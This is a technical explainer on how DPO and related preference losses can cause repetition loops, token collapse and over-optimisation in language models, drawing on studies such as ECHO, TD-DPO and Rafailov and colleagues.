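Each token a model generates becomes part of the context for the next. Language models learn in pretraining to continue patterns, so a phrase that already appears twice becomes a likely candidate for a third appearance. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) that a phrase became more probable with each repetition. They studied models without preference training, so loops can occur without DPO. Later researchers tried to reduce repetition by changing decoding methods and training losses.

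A small change in probabilities can cause endless repetition. Suppose a model has just asked "What type of machine is it?" and gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 50% and the first word of the same question 40%. Under greedy decoding, the model stops there. If training reverses the two figures, the model repeats the question. Each repetition makes another more likely, so the probability of the end-of-sequence token falls further behind.

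Sampling can end a loop, but not reliably. If the model had a constant 2% chance of stopping after each copy, only 13% of loops would last for 100 copies. But if the chance started at 20% and halved with each copy, about 65% of loops would never end.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied endless repetition inside 23 models from four families. In a representative case, the model's activations moved from a region typical of ordinary text to one typical of repetition and stayed there. They conclude that SFT tends to rebuild the internal structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how often the model uses the structure it already has. If that is true of DPO, preference training could cause endless repetition by making existing loops easier to enter, without creating new ones.

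### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland suggest that DPO causes this repetition through the squeezing effect. This effect favours the most likely token and can take probability even from tokens that training did not penalise.

Suppose the model has just finished a sentence about Canberra. It gives "The", which would start another sentence, a probability of 0.70, the end-of-sequence token 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.05. The rejected response has "Sydney" at this point. A gradient step of size $\eta$ against a token $y$ changes the logits as follows:

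$$z_y \to z_y - \eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

With $\eta = 1$, the logit of "Sydney" falls by 0.95, while that of "The" rises by 0.70 and that of the end-of-sequence token by 0.25. The softmax therefore multiplies the three probabilities by 0.39, 2.01 and 1.28 respectively, and then divides them by their new total, 1.75. The table shows the result, along with two variations:

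| Step | "The" | End-of-sequence token | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| One step against "Sydney" | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Three steps against "Sydney" | 95% | 5% | 0.03% |
| One step against "The" | 58% | 36% | 6% |

The first training step against "Sydney" lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token by about 7 percentage points and that of "Sydney" by only about 4, even though the end-of-sequence token was not penalised. The end-of-sequence token's logit rose, but the logit of "The" rose more, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

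For small steps, there is an exact condition for a token that nobody penalised to gain probability:

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.555 − 0.05 = 0.505. "The" is above this threshold and the end-of-sequence token is far below it, so the end-of-sequence token loses probability however small the step is. The step size of 1, which is 20 times the starting weight of 0.05 in the earlier example of token updates, only makes the effect easy to see.

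The threshold rises when the distribution is more concentrated, because the sum of squares is then larger. It also rises when the penalised token is less likely. If all tokens start out equally likely, the threshold is zero and every other token gains.

### Why off-policy rejected answers make it worse

A model usually gives fairly high probabilities to the tokens in its own answers, so penalising one of them frees a useful amount of probability for the alternatives, as the last row of the table shows. An off-policy answer is more likely to contain tokens that the model would hardly ever write. Penalising these frees almost no probability, so any large gain in the most likely token's probability has to come from other tokens.

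Ren and Sutherland showed the difference with a simple classifier that had 50 possible outputs and favoured seven of them. When they pushed down the most likely output, its probability moved to the other favoured outputs and the rest hardly changed. They then went back to the original classifier and pushed down an output with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. This time the most likely output became much more likely, and even the other favoured outputs lost probability.

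*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO's weight often stays large enough to keep pushing down the probability of the rejected tokens. A rejected answer gets the full initial weight even if it was very unlikely from the start.

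*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks prediction errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Pushing against a rejected answer reverses the sign, so errors grow fastest in those same directions. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but squeezing is only one proposed cause of displacement.

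### What happened in real DPO runs

Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 off-policy pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text during training, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Nearly all of these became less likely as DPO continued, so the lost probability must have moved to other text.

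Under teacher forcing, the model's most likely next token can be identified at every position in a chosen response, whether or not it matches the token in the response. The summed log-probability of these most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. Ren saw a similar rise when the preceding text consisted of random words, so the effect also occurred in contexts quite unlike the training answers.

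Two other results fit the theory. After more SFT, other responses lost probability faster once DPO began. The squeezing effect predicts this, since longer SFT concentrates the distribution and leaves the rejected responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland also ran SFT on both halves of each pair, which made the rejected responses likely before DPO started. The summed log-probability of the favourite tokens then dropped at the start of DPO and finished lower than in the ordinary run.

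They did not track an on-policy DPO run in the same way, because its answers keep changing. The claim that on-policy pairs reduce squeezing in language models therefore rests on the classifier and this SFT experiment, which only imitates on-policy data.

The link to repetition is weaker still. The summed log-probability measures how concentrated the model's predictions are, not whether it repeats itself. Ren and Sutherland argue that concentrated predictions make repeated phrases easier to sample, but they support this with examples rather than a count. When they compared answers to 1,000 test prompts, they left out degenerate answers, which reduced the number of answers only slightly, so loops were probably rare in those runs.

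Concentration makes sampled text more like greedy text, which is more prone to loops, but it can't explain every loop. A greedy answer can only start looping if some token overtakes the one that used to come first. In the formula for the logits, the likelier of two unpenalised tokens always gets the larger push, so their order doesn't change, and greedy decoding picks the same token as before unless that token was penalised. A new token can come first if training penalises the end-of-sequence token directly, or if updates from other contexts change the order through the shared weights.

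### Does the upward push cancel it?

The calculation above leaves out the chosen response. Razin and colleagues objected that the upward push on that response offsets the squeezing effect when both responses share the same hidden state. Ren accepts this for a single step in a shared context but argues that it fails over a whole answer, because the upward and downward pushes cancel less and less once the two responses diverge.

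Ren adds that upward pushes spread probability out, because many continuations of a sentence are acceptable and different examples raise different tokens. Downward pushes instead reinforce one another, because they mostly send probability to whichever token is already most likely.

A small experiment supports this, using a model with a 16-token vocabulary that learned to predict each token from the one before it. Ren drew the positive and negative training sequences at random from the same source, so there was no real pattern to learn. Training only on positive sequences made the predictions flatter, while adding negative sequences of the same length and with equal weight made them more concentrated. The concentration must therefore have come from the training method. But this model had fixed random features instead of a real network's hidden states, so the experiment shows that the effects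 can accumulate, but not how strongly they do in a language model.

### Why the end-of-sequence token is vulnerable

The end-of-sequence token normally appears in both responses in a pair, but after different text, so the opposite pushes on it may not cancel, as with "sentiment" in the earlier example. If the model represents the two endings almost identically and the token is more likely at the end of the chosen response than at the end of the rejected one, training makes stopping less likely after both. If the token is more likely at the end of the rejected response, training makes stopping more likely.

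An ordinary word appears in only some of the pairs, but the end-of-sequence token can get a leftover push from almost every pair. If most of these pushes have the same sign, they add up.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when formatting and termination tokens contributed to the DPO loss, models could repeat text at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. The developers therefore left these tokens out of the loss for both the preferred and rejected responses. They suspected that tokens common to both responses create a conflict, because the model has to make the same tokens more and less likely at once.

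This may also help to explain why DPO can stop a model from looping when the rejected responses are loops. A loop cut off at the length limit has no end-of-sequence token unless the training software adds one. Without that token in the rejected response, only the chosen response directly affects the token's probability, and the effect is to raise it.

### A repair that reduced sycophancy and increased repetition

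In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured both the repair and its side effects in Chinese-language models that play a therapist in dialogues with autistic children. If a child says that excavators have wings, the model should not agree, and if the child changes the subject, it should return to the question. They counted agreeing with the mistake or following the change of subject as sycophancy.

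They first used SFT to teach the models this style of dialogue. To build preference pairs, they took real dialogue histories and had GPT-4.1 write mistaken or evasive replies for the child. The SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B then answered as the therapist. If its answer was sycophantic, it became the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 edited it as little as possible to produce the chosen one. If the answer was good, it became the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 made a similarly small edit to produce a worse, rejected one. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

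Lai and colleagues then compared ordinary DPO with token-level difference DPO (TD-DPO). When TD-DPO adds up the rejected response's log-probability, it counts tokens shared with the chosen response at half weight and tokens that differ at double weight. All tokens in the chosen response keep their normal weight.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 182 test prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging sycophancy, were:

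| Model | Non-sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Answers of 30 tokens or more | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36% | 26.8 | 33.0% | 0.82% |
| SFT | 58% | 9.5 | 2.2% | 0.98% |
| DPO | 87% | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.13% |
| TD-DPO | 92% | 7.8 | 0.5% | 0.33% |

The repetition rate is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that have already appeared in that answer, not the share of answers that loop. The base model's answers were the longest but not especially repetitive, so length alone does not explain DPO's higher rate.

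DPO greatly reduced sycophancy but made repetition about four times as common. In one test dialogue, the SFT model's reply agreed with a child that excavators have wings. The DPO model's reply corrected the child but then repeated "What type of machine is it?" many times. This reply could pass a test that measured only sycophancy. TD-DPO's advantage over DPO on sycophancy is less certain because it is 10 of the 182 prompts with GPT-4.1 as judge but only 3 with DeepSeek-V4.

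### What the token measurements add

Lai and colleagues tested whether the models would stop at the right place by supplying each reference answer under teacher forcing and measuring the probability of the end-of-sequence token immediately after it. This probability was substantially lower for the DPO model than for the SFT model, while TD-DPO stayed close to SFT. They then let each model continue greedily for 16 more tokens. The DPO model's median probability of stopping remained lower, and in more cases the probability never rose above 30%.

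Relative to the SFT model, DPO and TD-DPO changed the log-probabilities of the edited tokens in the reference answers by similar amounts, but DPO changed those of the shared tokens more. On a separate test set of ordinary therapy dialogues, the average negative log-likelihood of the reference answers was 2.25 after SFT, 2.71 after DPO and 2.51 after TD-DPO. Lower values mean that the model assigns the answers higher probability.

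These measurements fit the idea that DPO disturbs tokens common to both responses, but they are only correlations. Variants of the method provide a more direct test, because they change how strongly the loss pushes on shared tokens:

| Method | Upward weight on shared tokens (chosen response) | Downward weight on shared tokens (rejected response) | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33% |
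| Masked DPO | 0 | 0 | 0.45% |
| Reweighting of both responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 4.13% |
| Reweighting of the chosen response only | 0.5 | 1 | 5.28% |

Masked DPO, which removes all shared tokens from the loss, is the most informative variant. Meta did much the same with formatting and termination tokens. Compared with ordinary DPO, masked DPO cut the repetition rate by 89% and slightly raised the share of non-sycophantic answers, from 87% to 88%. This suggests that including shared tokens in the loss caused most of the extra repetition. Lai and colleagues, however, stress that masked DPO does worse than TD-DPO, and take this as evidence that shared tokens help to stabilise training.

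The weights may also explain why repetition differs among the other variants. Repetition was highest when the downward weight on shared tokens exceeded the upward weight, and lowest when the upward weight was larger. When the two weights were equal, repetition rose with their size. The end-of-sequence token is probably one of the shared tokens, so unequal weights would affect how likely the model is to stop. But the variants also changed the weights on differing tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared-token weights.

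The length of the training responses may also contribute to the repetition. The chosen responses averaged 16 characters and the rejected ones 13, so DPO may partly have taught the model to prefer longer answers, which could make it less likely to stop even without a conflict over shared tokens. The difference in length was not enough by itself, because TD-DPO and masked DPO used the same pairs without producing such long answers.

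Making the two responses in each pair less alike did not reduce repetition. When Lai and colleagues let GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers freely, the average similarity between the responses fell from 37% to 22%, but DPO's repetition rate was 4.57%, slightly higher than with minimal edits.

### Why only some prompts loop

After DPO, only 19 of the 182 test answers reached 30 tokens, compared with 4 after SFT. If the other 163 answers had kept the SFT average of 9.5 tokens, those 19 would have averaged about 88. So most answers probably stayed short while a few ran very long. The feedback in free generation would produce this pattern, because an answer that stops in time looks normal however close it came to looping.

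In the one direct comparison, the repetition rate after DPO was almost the same on prompts like the training pairs (4.13%) as on the ordinary therapy dialogues (4.34%). Before DPO, the rate on the ordinary dialogues was only 0.58%, so repetition can spread beyond the kind of prompt that a repair targets. Both sets of prompts came from the same clinical setting, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with, say, a request for computer code. Prompts that differ more from the training pairs may be riskier, because the pairs provide no direct guidance on how to answer them. Ren's finding that predictions became more concentrated even after random words is consistent with this.

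Longer answers should be more likely to loop because they give the model more chances to start repeating itself. If the chance were 0.1% at each token, about 1% of 10-token answers would start looping, compared with 39% of 500-token answers. This is an inference from how generation works, not a measured rate, and the therapy answers were too short to test it.

Uncertainty about how to continue is probably another trigger, though this is also an inference. The squeezing effect is weaker when the probabilities are spread out, but a smaller change is then enough to alter their order. If the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 30% and the start of a repeated sentence has 27%, a relative shift of just over 0.1 in their logits makes the repetition more likely than stopping. With probabilities of 90% and 5%, the shift would have to be almost 2.9. A model may therefore be especially easy to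 push into a loop when its answer is complete but the end-of-sequence token is not clearly the most likely.

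## Can ranking scores improve while the model stops producing usable text?

With some preference losses, ranking scores can improve while the model stops producing usable text. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. The team trained Llama-2-7B to rank answers, and on unseen lists of four answers, the model gave the best one the highest score 99.5% of the time. Yet almost every text it generated repeated the fragment "textt" over and over.

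The model trained with ordinary DPO did not collapse in this study, even with three times the usual amount of training. A reward model rated its answers higher than the base model's on about two thirds of prompts. The collapse came from training with a related loss that pushes the scores apart for much longer.

### High ranking accuracy and unusable text

The main loss in the study differs from DPO in two ways. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the sum, and it has no reference model. For a pair of answers it is

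$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. For a ranked list of four, the loss compares the best answer with the other three, then the second with the remaining two, then the third with the last.

Li and colleagues used two datasets. One has 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. The other is UltraFeedback, which they mostly used as pairs. They trained LoRA adapters in most runs and set beta to 0.12 for most of the data. In their base setup, they trained for three passes over the data, or 504 steps on the driving lists.

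The 99.5% comes from 600 driving lists that the model had not seen. The model also ordered more than 94% of individual pairs correctly. Both figures use raw log-probability per token. But an automatic test classed 96% of the model's generated samples as degenerate. The token "textt", which the base model would hardly ever write, received 89% of the probability that training moved away from other tokens.

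The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse within six times the base budget. The models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six collapsed within the base budget, including these first three:

| Model | Training budget | Token that took over | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1× | `textt` | 96% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1× | `/*****/` | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | `.scalablytyped` | 18% |
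| OLMo-3-7B | 3× | a quotation mark with four line breaks | 96% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6× | `contador` | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6× | none | 11% |

The 14 collapsed models include some that still wrote mostly non-repetitive text, because a model counted as collapsed if one token took most of the displaced probability or if most samples were degenerate. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the repetition test flagged fewer than a quarter of samples. However, the test can miss damaged text that keeps changing its surface form, and loops that begin only after the answer should have ended.

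Most of these results come from a single run each. Li and colleagues repeated their main Llama-2 settings with two further random seeds, and the model collapsed onto the same token each time. Two earlier runs, which updated all the weights, led them to estimate that collapse depends on the learning rate summed over all steps. They recorded a prediction that a new run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

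### How a shared shift makes one token the favourite

Li and colleagues compared the models' final hidden states before and after training. Averaged over an answer, the change pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt, for chosen and rejected responses alike. If $h$ is the original hidden state and $b$ the shared shift, the logit of a token with vector $W_z$ becomes

$$\langle W_z, h+b\rangle = \langle W_z, h\rangle + \langle W_z, b\rangle.$$

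The second term doesn't depend on the context, so the shift favours the same tokens everywhere.

Suppose the base model's preferred next token leads "textt" by 20 nats, and the shift raises the logit of "textt" by 25 more than that of the preferred token. "textt" now leads by 5 nats, and the log-probability of the preferred token has fallen from close to 0 to about −5. If this happens at every position in both answers, both average scores fall by about 5 nats and their difference doesn't change, so the damage doesn't affect the loss.

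To measure this in real models, Li and colleagues added the learned shift to the base model's hidden states and scored 200 held-out lists again. The changes, in nats per token, were:

| Model and data | Chosen score | Rejected score | Average size of the change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
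| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |

In some cases, training as a whole lowered the scores less than the shift alone did, because the rest of the change in the hidden states partly offset the shift. In the driving run, the shift alone lowered the chosen score by 65 nats, while training as a whole lowered it by 21.

Training doesn't correct the shift because the ranking loss is insensitive to it, but that doesn't explain why the shift arises. It arises partly because fine-tuning produces a shift even without the ranking loss. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only to imitate the chosen driving responses, a shared shift still appeared, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, so no token dominated the output. The ranking loss seems to determine which tokens' logits the shift raises and how large the shift becomes.

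This is an extreme case of likelihood displacement, but it differs from the squeezing effect, which favours tokens that are already likely. The tokens that took over here typically started 17 to 39 nats behind the base model's preferred ones. Tokens with long vectors gain most from a given shift, and in many models the longest vectors belong to rare tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that every model they tested had tokens it had barely been trained on, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. But ordinary tokens can take over too, as when Llama-2-7B collapsed onto "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

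A token can take over once the advantage it gains from the shift exceeds the base model's preference against it. Li and colleagues call the ratio of that advantage to that preference the dose, which is 25/20 = 1.25 in the example. Across 510 snapshots of training runs, no such token ranked first at more than half of positions while the median dose was below one. But a dose above one was not always enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose for the fragment "e" reached 2.75, and the model still wrote nearly normal text.

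*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) had already compared DPO to adding a vector to a model's hidden states. As *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) explains, the direction of that vector separates the chosen token from the rejected one, and treating it as the same for all examples is only a local approximation. The shift in *ECHO*, by contrast, hardly separates the two responses.

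### Four tests of the cause

A shift that accompanies collapse might be only a symptom of it. Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the shift in four ways.

They first added only the shift to the base model's hidden states, leaving out everything else that training had changed in them. The repeated token then ranked first at nearly every position in the rejected responses. It rarely did when they added only the other changes.

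Next, during training, they subtracted the shift from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses, so a shift towards one token no longer helped to lower those scores. In the main Llama-2 run, no single token became dominant. The shift kept most of its length but now pointed in a direction that had little effect on the logits.

In the third test, the researchers injected the learned shift into an untouched base model. The repeated token dominated the output on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. Half of the shift was enough to rank the token first, but a quarter was not. When the researchers removed the part of the shift that pointed at the repeated token, the model collapsed onto a different token, so banning a single token would not reliably fix the problem.

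Finally, they subtracted half of the shift's effect on the logits while a collapsed model generated text. This cut the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 held-out prompts. Lowering only the logit of "textt" left 22% of answers degenerate. The recovered model wrote normal text, but it did not produce answers in the required format, which it had never learned.

Together these tests are strong evidence that the shift caused the collapse in the runs examined. The second and fourth are narrower because both concern the main Llama-2 setting.

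### Why ordinary DPO held up

Although the loss never quite stops pushing, Li and colleagues take a margin of 5 as the practical stopping point, where the weight is about 1% of its starting value. They then work out how large a gap per token each loss requires to get there, and call this its demand:

- The per-token loss with beta at 0.12 requires 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token.
- SimPO, a variant of DPO that also averages over tokens and has no reference model, requires about 2.4 nats. Its beta was 2.5, and it adds a target of 1 to the margin, which gives 6/2.5.
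- Ordinary DPO with beta at 0.1 requires 50 nats over the whole answer. Spread over an average of 182 tokens, this is about 0.3 nats per token.

Over an answer of 182 tokens, the first loss would keep pushing until the gap reached about 7,600 nats.

The table compares runs on UltraFeedback pairs, using Llama-2-7B unless another model is listed. The last column is the share of prompts on which Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

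| Loss | Budget | Demand in nats per token | Median dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from an SFT model, Llama-3-8B | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
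| SimPO from an SFT model, Llama-3-8B | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| Ordinary DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Training with the per-token loss collapsed even with a reference model, so the reference model is not what kept DPO from collapsing. DPO also produced a shared shift, but it was shorter and had little effect on any particular token. DPO's 66% to 68% is modest, because the starting model had no instruction training and the dataset's chosen responses beat it on 96% of prompts. None of the DPO runs started from a model that had been through SFT, whereas most targeted repairs do.

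At the base budget, SimPO caused a second kind of damage, turning the model's samples into strings of unrelated words, which repetition tests don't detect. None of the samples looped, but the reward model scored the base model's answer higher on about nine in ten prompts. Starting from an SFT model helped at first, but at three times the budget the trained model's answer scored higher on only 34% of prompts, even though the automatic test flagged no samples as degenerate.

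Demand probably explains much of the difference between these losses, but not all of it. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with beta as low as 0.0003, for which their formula gives a demand of over 90 nats per token, and the dose still did not exceed one. One possible reason is that DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. If every token becomes less likely by the same amount, the total falls more for a longer answer, so the DPO margin changes when the two answers differ in length. If a loss averages log-probabilities per token instead, this shift cancels out.

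Averaging over tokens does not always make the requirement high. *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small language model, describes DPO with average log-probabilities and a beta of 5, which by the same formula requires only 1 nat per token. Unlike most of the models in *ECHO*, this model had also been through other training before its preference stage.

The learning rate also matters. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) warn in the code repository for *SimPO* that a rate of 0.00001 can lead to incoherent or completely repetitive answers, and they recommend rates 10 to 33 times lower. The adapter runs in *ECHO* used a rate of 0.00001. However, adapters usually tolerate higher rates than full training, and the full-training runs used a rate at the top of the recommended range, so an excessive learning rate does not adequately explain all the collapses.

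### Better ranking went with worse answers

Li and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, covering the losses above and several variants. For each run, they measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly by raw log-probability per token, and how often Skywork-Reward-V2 scored its answers above the base model's. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.78, so models that ranked pairs more accurately tended to beat the base model less often. With a second reward model, ArmoRM, the correlation was −0.79.

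This correlation mostly reflects a difference between two groups of runs. Six runs, the three DPO runs and three that included a supervised term, had a ranking accuracy of 63% to 66%, and Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred their answers on 52% to 68% of prompts. The other eleven had an accuracy of 67% to 76%, but Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred their answers on only 6% to 26% of prompts. Among those eleven, the correlation is only about −0.3, calculated from the rounded published figures. The result therefore shows that ranking accuracy can be badly misleading when comparing different losses, but not that each gain in accuracy makes a given model worse.

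The hidden shift may give an earlier warning. In seven of the nine collapsing models with regular snapshots, the token that later took over was already among the eight tokens the shift favoured most, in one case 1,200 steps ahead. A developer can measure this with only the starting model, the current model and a set of answers to score. But every run has a top eight, even a healthy one, so the developer would also need to check how strongly the shift favours those tokens. Li and colleagues measured the signal only in completed runs and did not test it as an alarm.

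### What the proposed remedy adds

The remedy excludes the shift from the loss, as in the second causal test, and penalises the shift's length, its largest effects on the logits, or both. On the driving lists, it also includes a supervised term for the chosen response. Li and colleagues tested it on four base models at budgets where ordinary training had made each one collapse. No single token came to dominate the output of any model, and at most about 12% of samples were degenerate. Accuracy on held-out pairs was between 94% and 96%, close to that of comparable runs without the remedy.

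They also compared it with simpler protections on Llama-2-7B, at three times the base budget. DPO-Positive penalises the model if the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. N-DPO discourages changes in the average log-probability of all the responses.

| Protection added to the ranking loss | Displaced probability taken by one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
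| Supervised term only | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Supervised term and control of the shift | 20% | 6–12% |

The full remedy did best on the internal measure, but the supervised term alone produced fewer degenerate samples. Li and colleagues explain that with this term the takeover can move to positions after the end of the desired answer, where short samples don't reveal it. That could still matter if a model fails to stop. On UltraFeedback, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the remedy's answers above the base model's on 65% of prompts, and those from the supervised term alone on 64%. Hiding the shift without a supervised term gave only 20%. Controlling the shift therefore has a clearer benefit on the internal measure than on the quality of the answers.

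The remedy also has limits with longer training. When OLMo models were trained for six times the base budget, each penalty kept the displaced probability from going to one kind of output, but it then went to another. Adding a penalty on the rest of the change in hidden states solved this for OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 samples began cycling through forms of the same word.

Such a complicated remedy is most justified when developers want to keep a high-demand loss. For example, training on whole lists taught the driving models to order the three worse answers correctly, while training on pairs tended to reverse that order. This advantage did not appear on UltraFeedback. The study gives little reason to add the remedy to ordinary DPO on single pairs.

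### A similar report from ordinary DPO

Bram Vanroy (2024) asked for help on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a DPO run whose scores looked excellent. Validation loss was 0.013 and ranking accuracy by implicit reward was 99.5%, but the model's answers often broke down after a token or two into endless copies of `/*****/`. Vanroy lowered the learning rate, removed one of the two datasets and shortened the maximum length. This seemed to work at first, but some prompts still set off the repetition.

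Mistral-7B-v0.3 repeated the same string in *ECHO*. Vanroy's post says only that the model was based on Mistral, but judging by the details, it was almost certainly an early version of a Dutch chat model. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (Vanroy, 2024) traces that model to Mistral 7B v0.1, which another developer had trained on 10 billion tokens of Dutch text before Vanroy added SFT and DPO. The paper reports that a beta of 0.01 led to repetition and hallucinations, so Vanroy chose 0.1 for the released version.

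According to its model card, the released model had a last logged validation loss of 0.0139 and an accuracy of 99.5%, almost identical to the failed run. But in the failed run, with beta at 0.01, an average loss of 0.013 requires the gap between chosen and rejected responses to have widened by at least 430 nats on average. In the released model, it had widened by about 117. The two runs also differed in other settings and probably in their data, so this comparison doesn't prove that beta alone made the difference.

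In the replies, the developer of another Mistral-based model said they had seen exactly the same string. Another user reported similar behaviour with Mistral 7B when beta was above 0.5, or after too many passes over the data, which a low beta alone wouldn't explain. Another had run DPO on Mistral several times without trouble.

The resemblance to *ECHO* does not show that the cause was the same. Vanroy used ordinary DPO on a model that had already been through SFT, while Li and colleagues used a per-token loss on a later version of the base model. Nobody has published a measurement of the hidden shift in Vanroy's failed model. The shared string could mean only that Mistral models tend to repeat this token when something goes wrong, whatever the cause.

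## What else can get worse during preference training?

After DPO, a model can still write fluently but answer worse than it did halfway through training. In the original DPO experiments, the win rate in dialogue peaked early and then slipped, a possible early sign of this problem. Researchers have since measured the decline, along with side effects that wouldn't show up if only the repaired failure were tested.

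### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when a model keeps improving on the measure that training optimises while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in RLHF. The researchers used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the second reward model and tracked how the first scored its answers. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would have the same problem.

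Output quality can also fall when preference training moves a model too far from its reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using three losses, including DPO, and seven values of beta. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the models' win rate rose to a peak and then fell.

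A formula that Gao and colleagues had introduced for RLHF also fitted these results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls with further drift. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

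When beta was small, most runs did best after about a quarter of one pass over the data and then declined, so stopping after a full pass can be too late. The smallest model drifted furthest and showed signs of decline almost at once.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the many possible answers that no preference pair covers. The DPO loss can be just as low when most of the probability has moved to answers nobody has judged, as Kim and colleagues also showed. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, training moved substantial probability to unseen sequences, although the DPO results were noisy.

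Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, where they trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise. With beta at 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence grew. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so a mismatch between labels and judge cannot explain the decline.

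They trace this to the way DPO limits drift. When the margin $m$ is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx 0.693 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The middle term rewards a wider margin and the squared term penalises large changes. If the answers come from the current model, the squared term acts on average like a KL penalty. But the answers in a fixed dataset become less typical of the model as it changes, so the squared term no longer limits changes in the model's own answers. In a toy problem with four possible answers, the squared term's gradient soon stopped matching the KL penalty's as beta was lowered, and could even point the opposite way.

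Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, saw the same rise and fall in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA adapters trained on UltraFeedback. The win rate against each model's starting version rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped, much later than in the summarisation runs. Both follow-up papers proposed a remedy, so the researchers had a reason to look for settings where DPO declines, but three groups have now found the pattern with different models and data.

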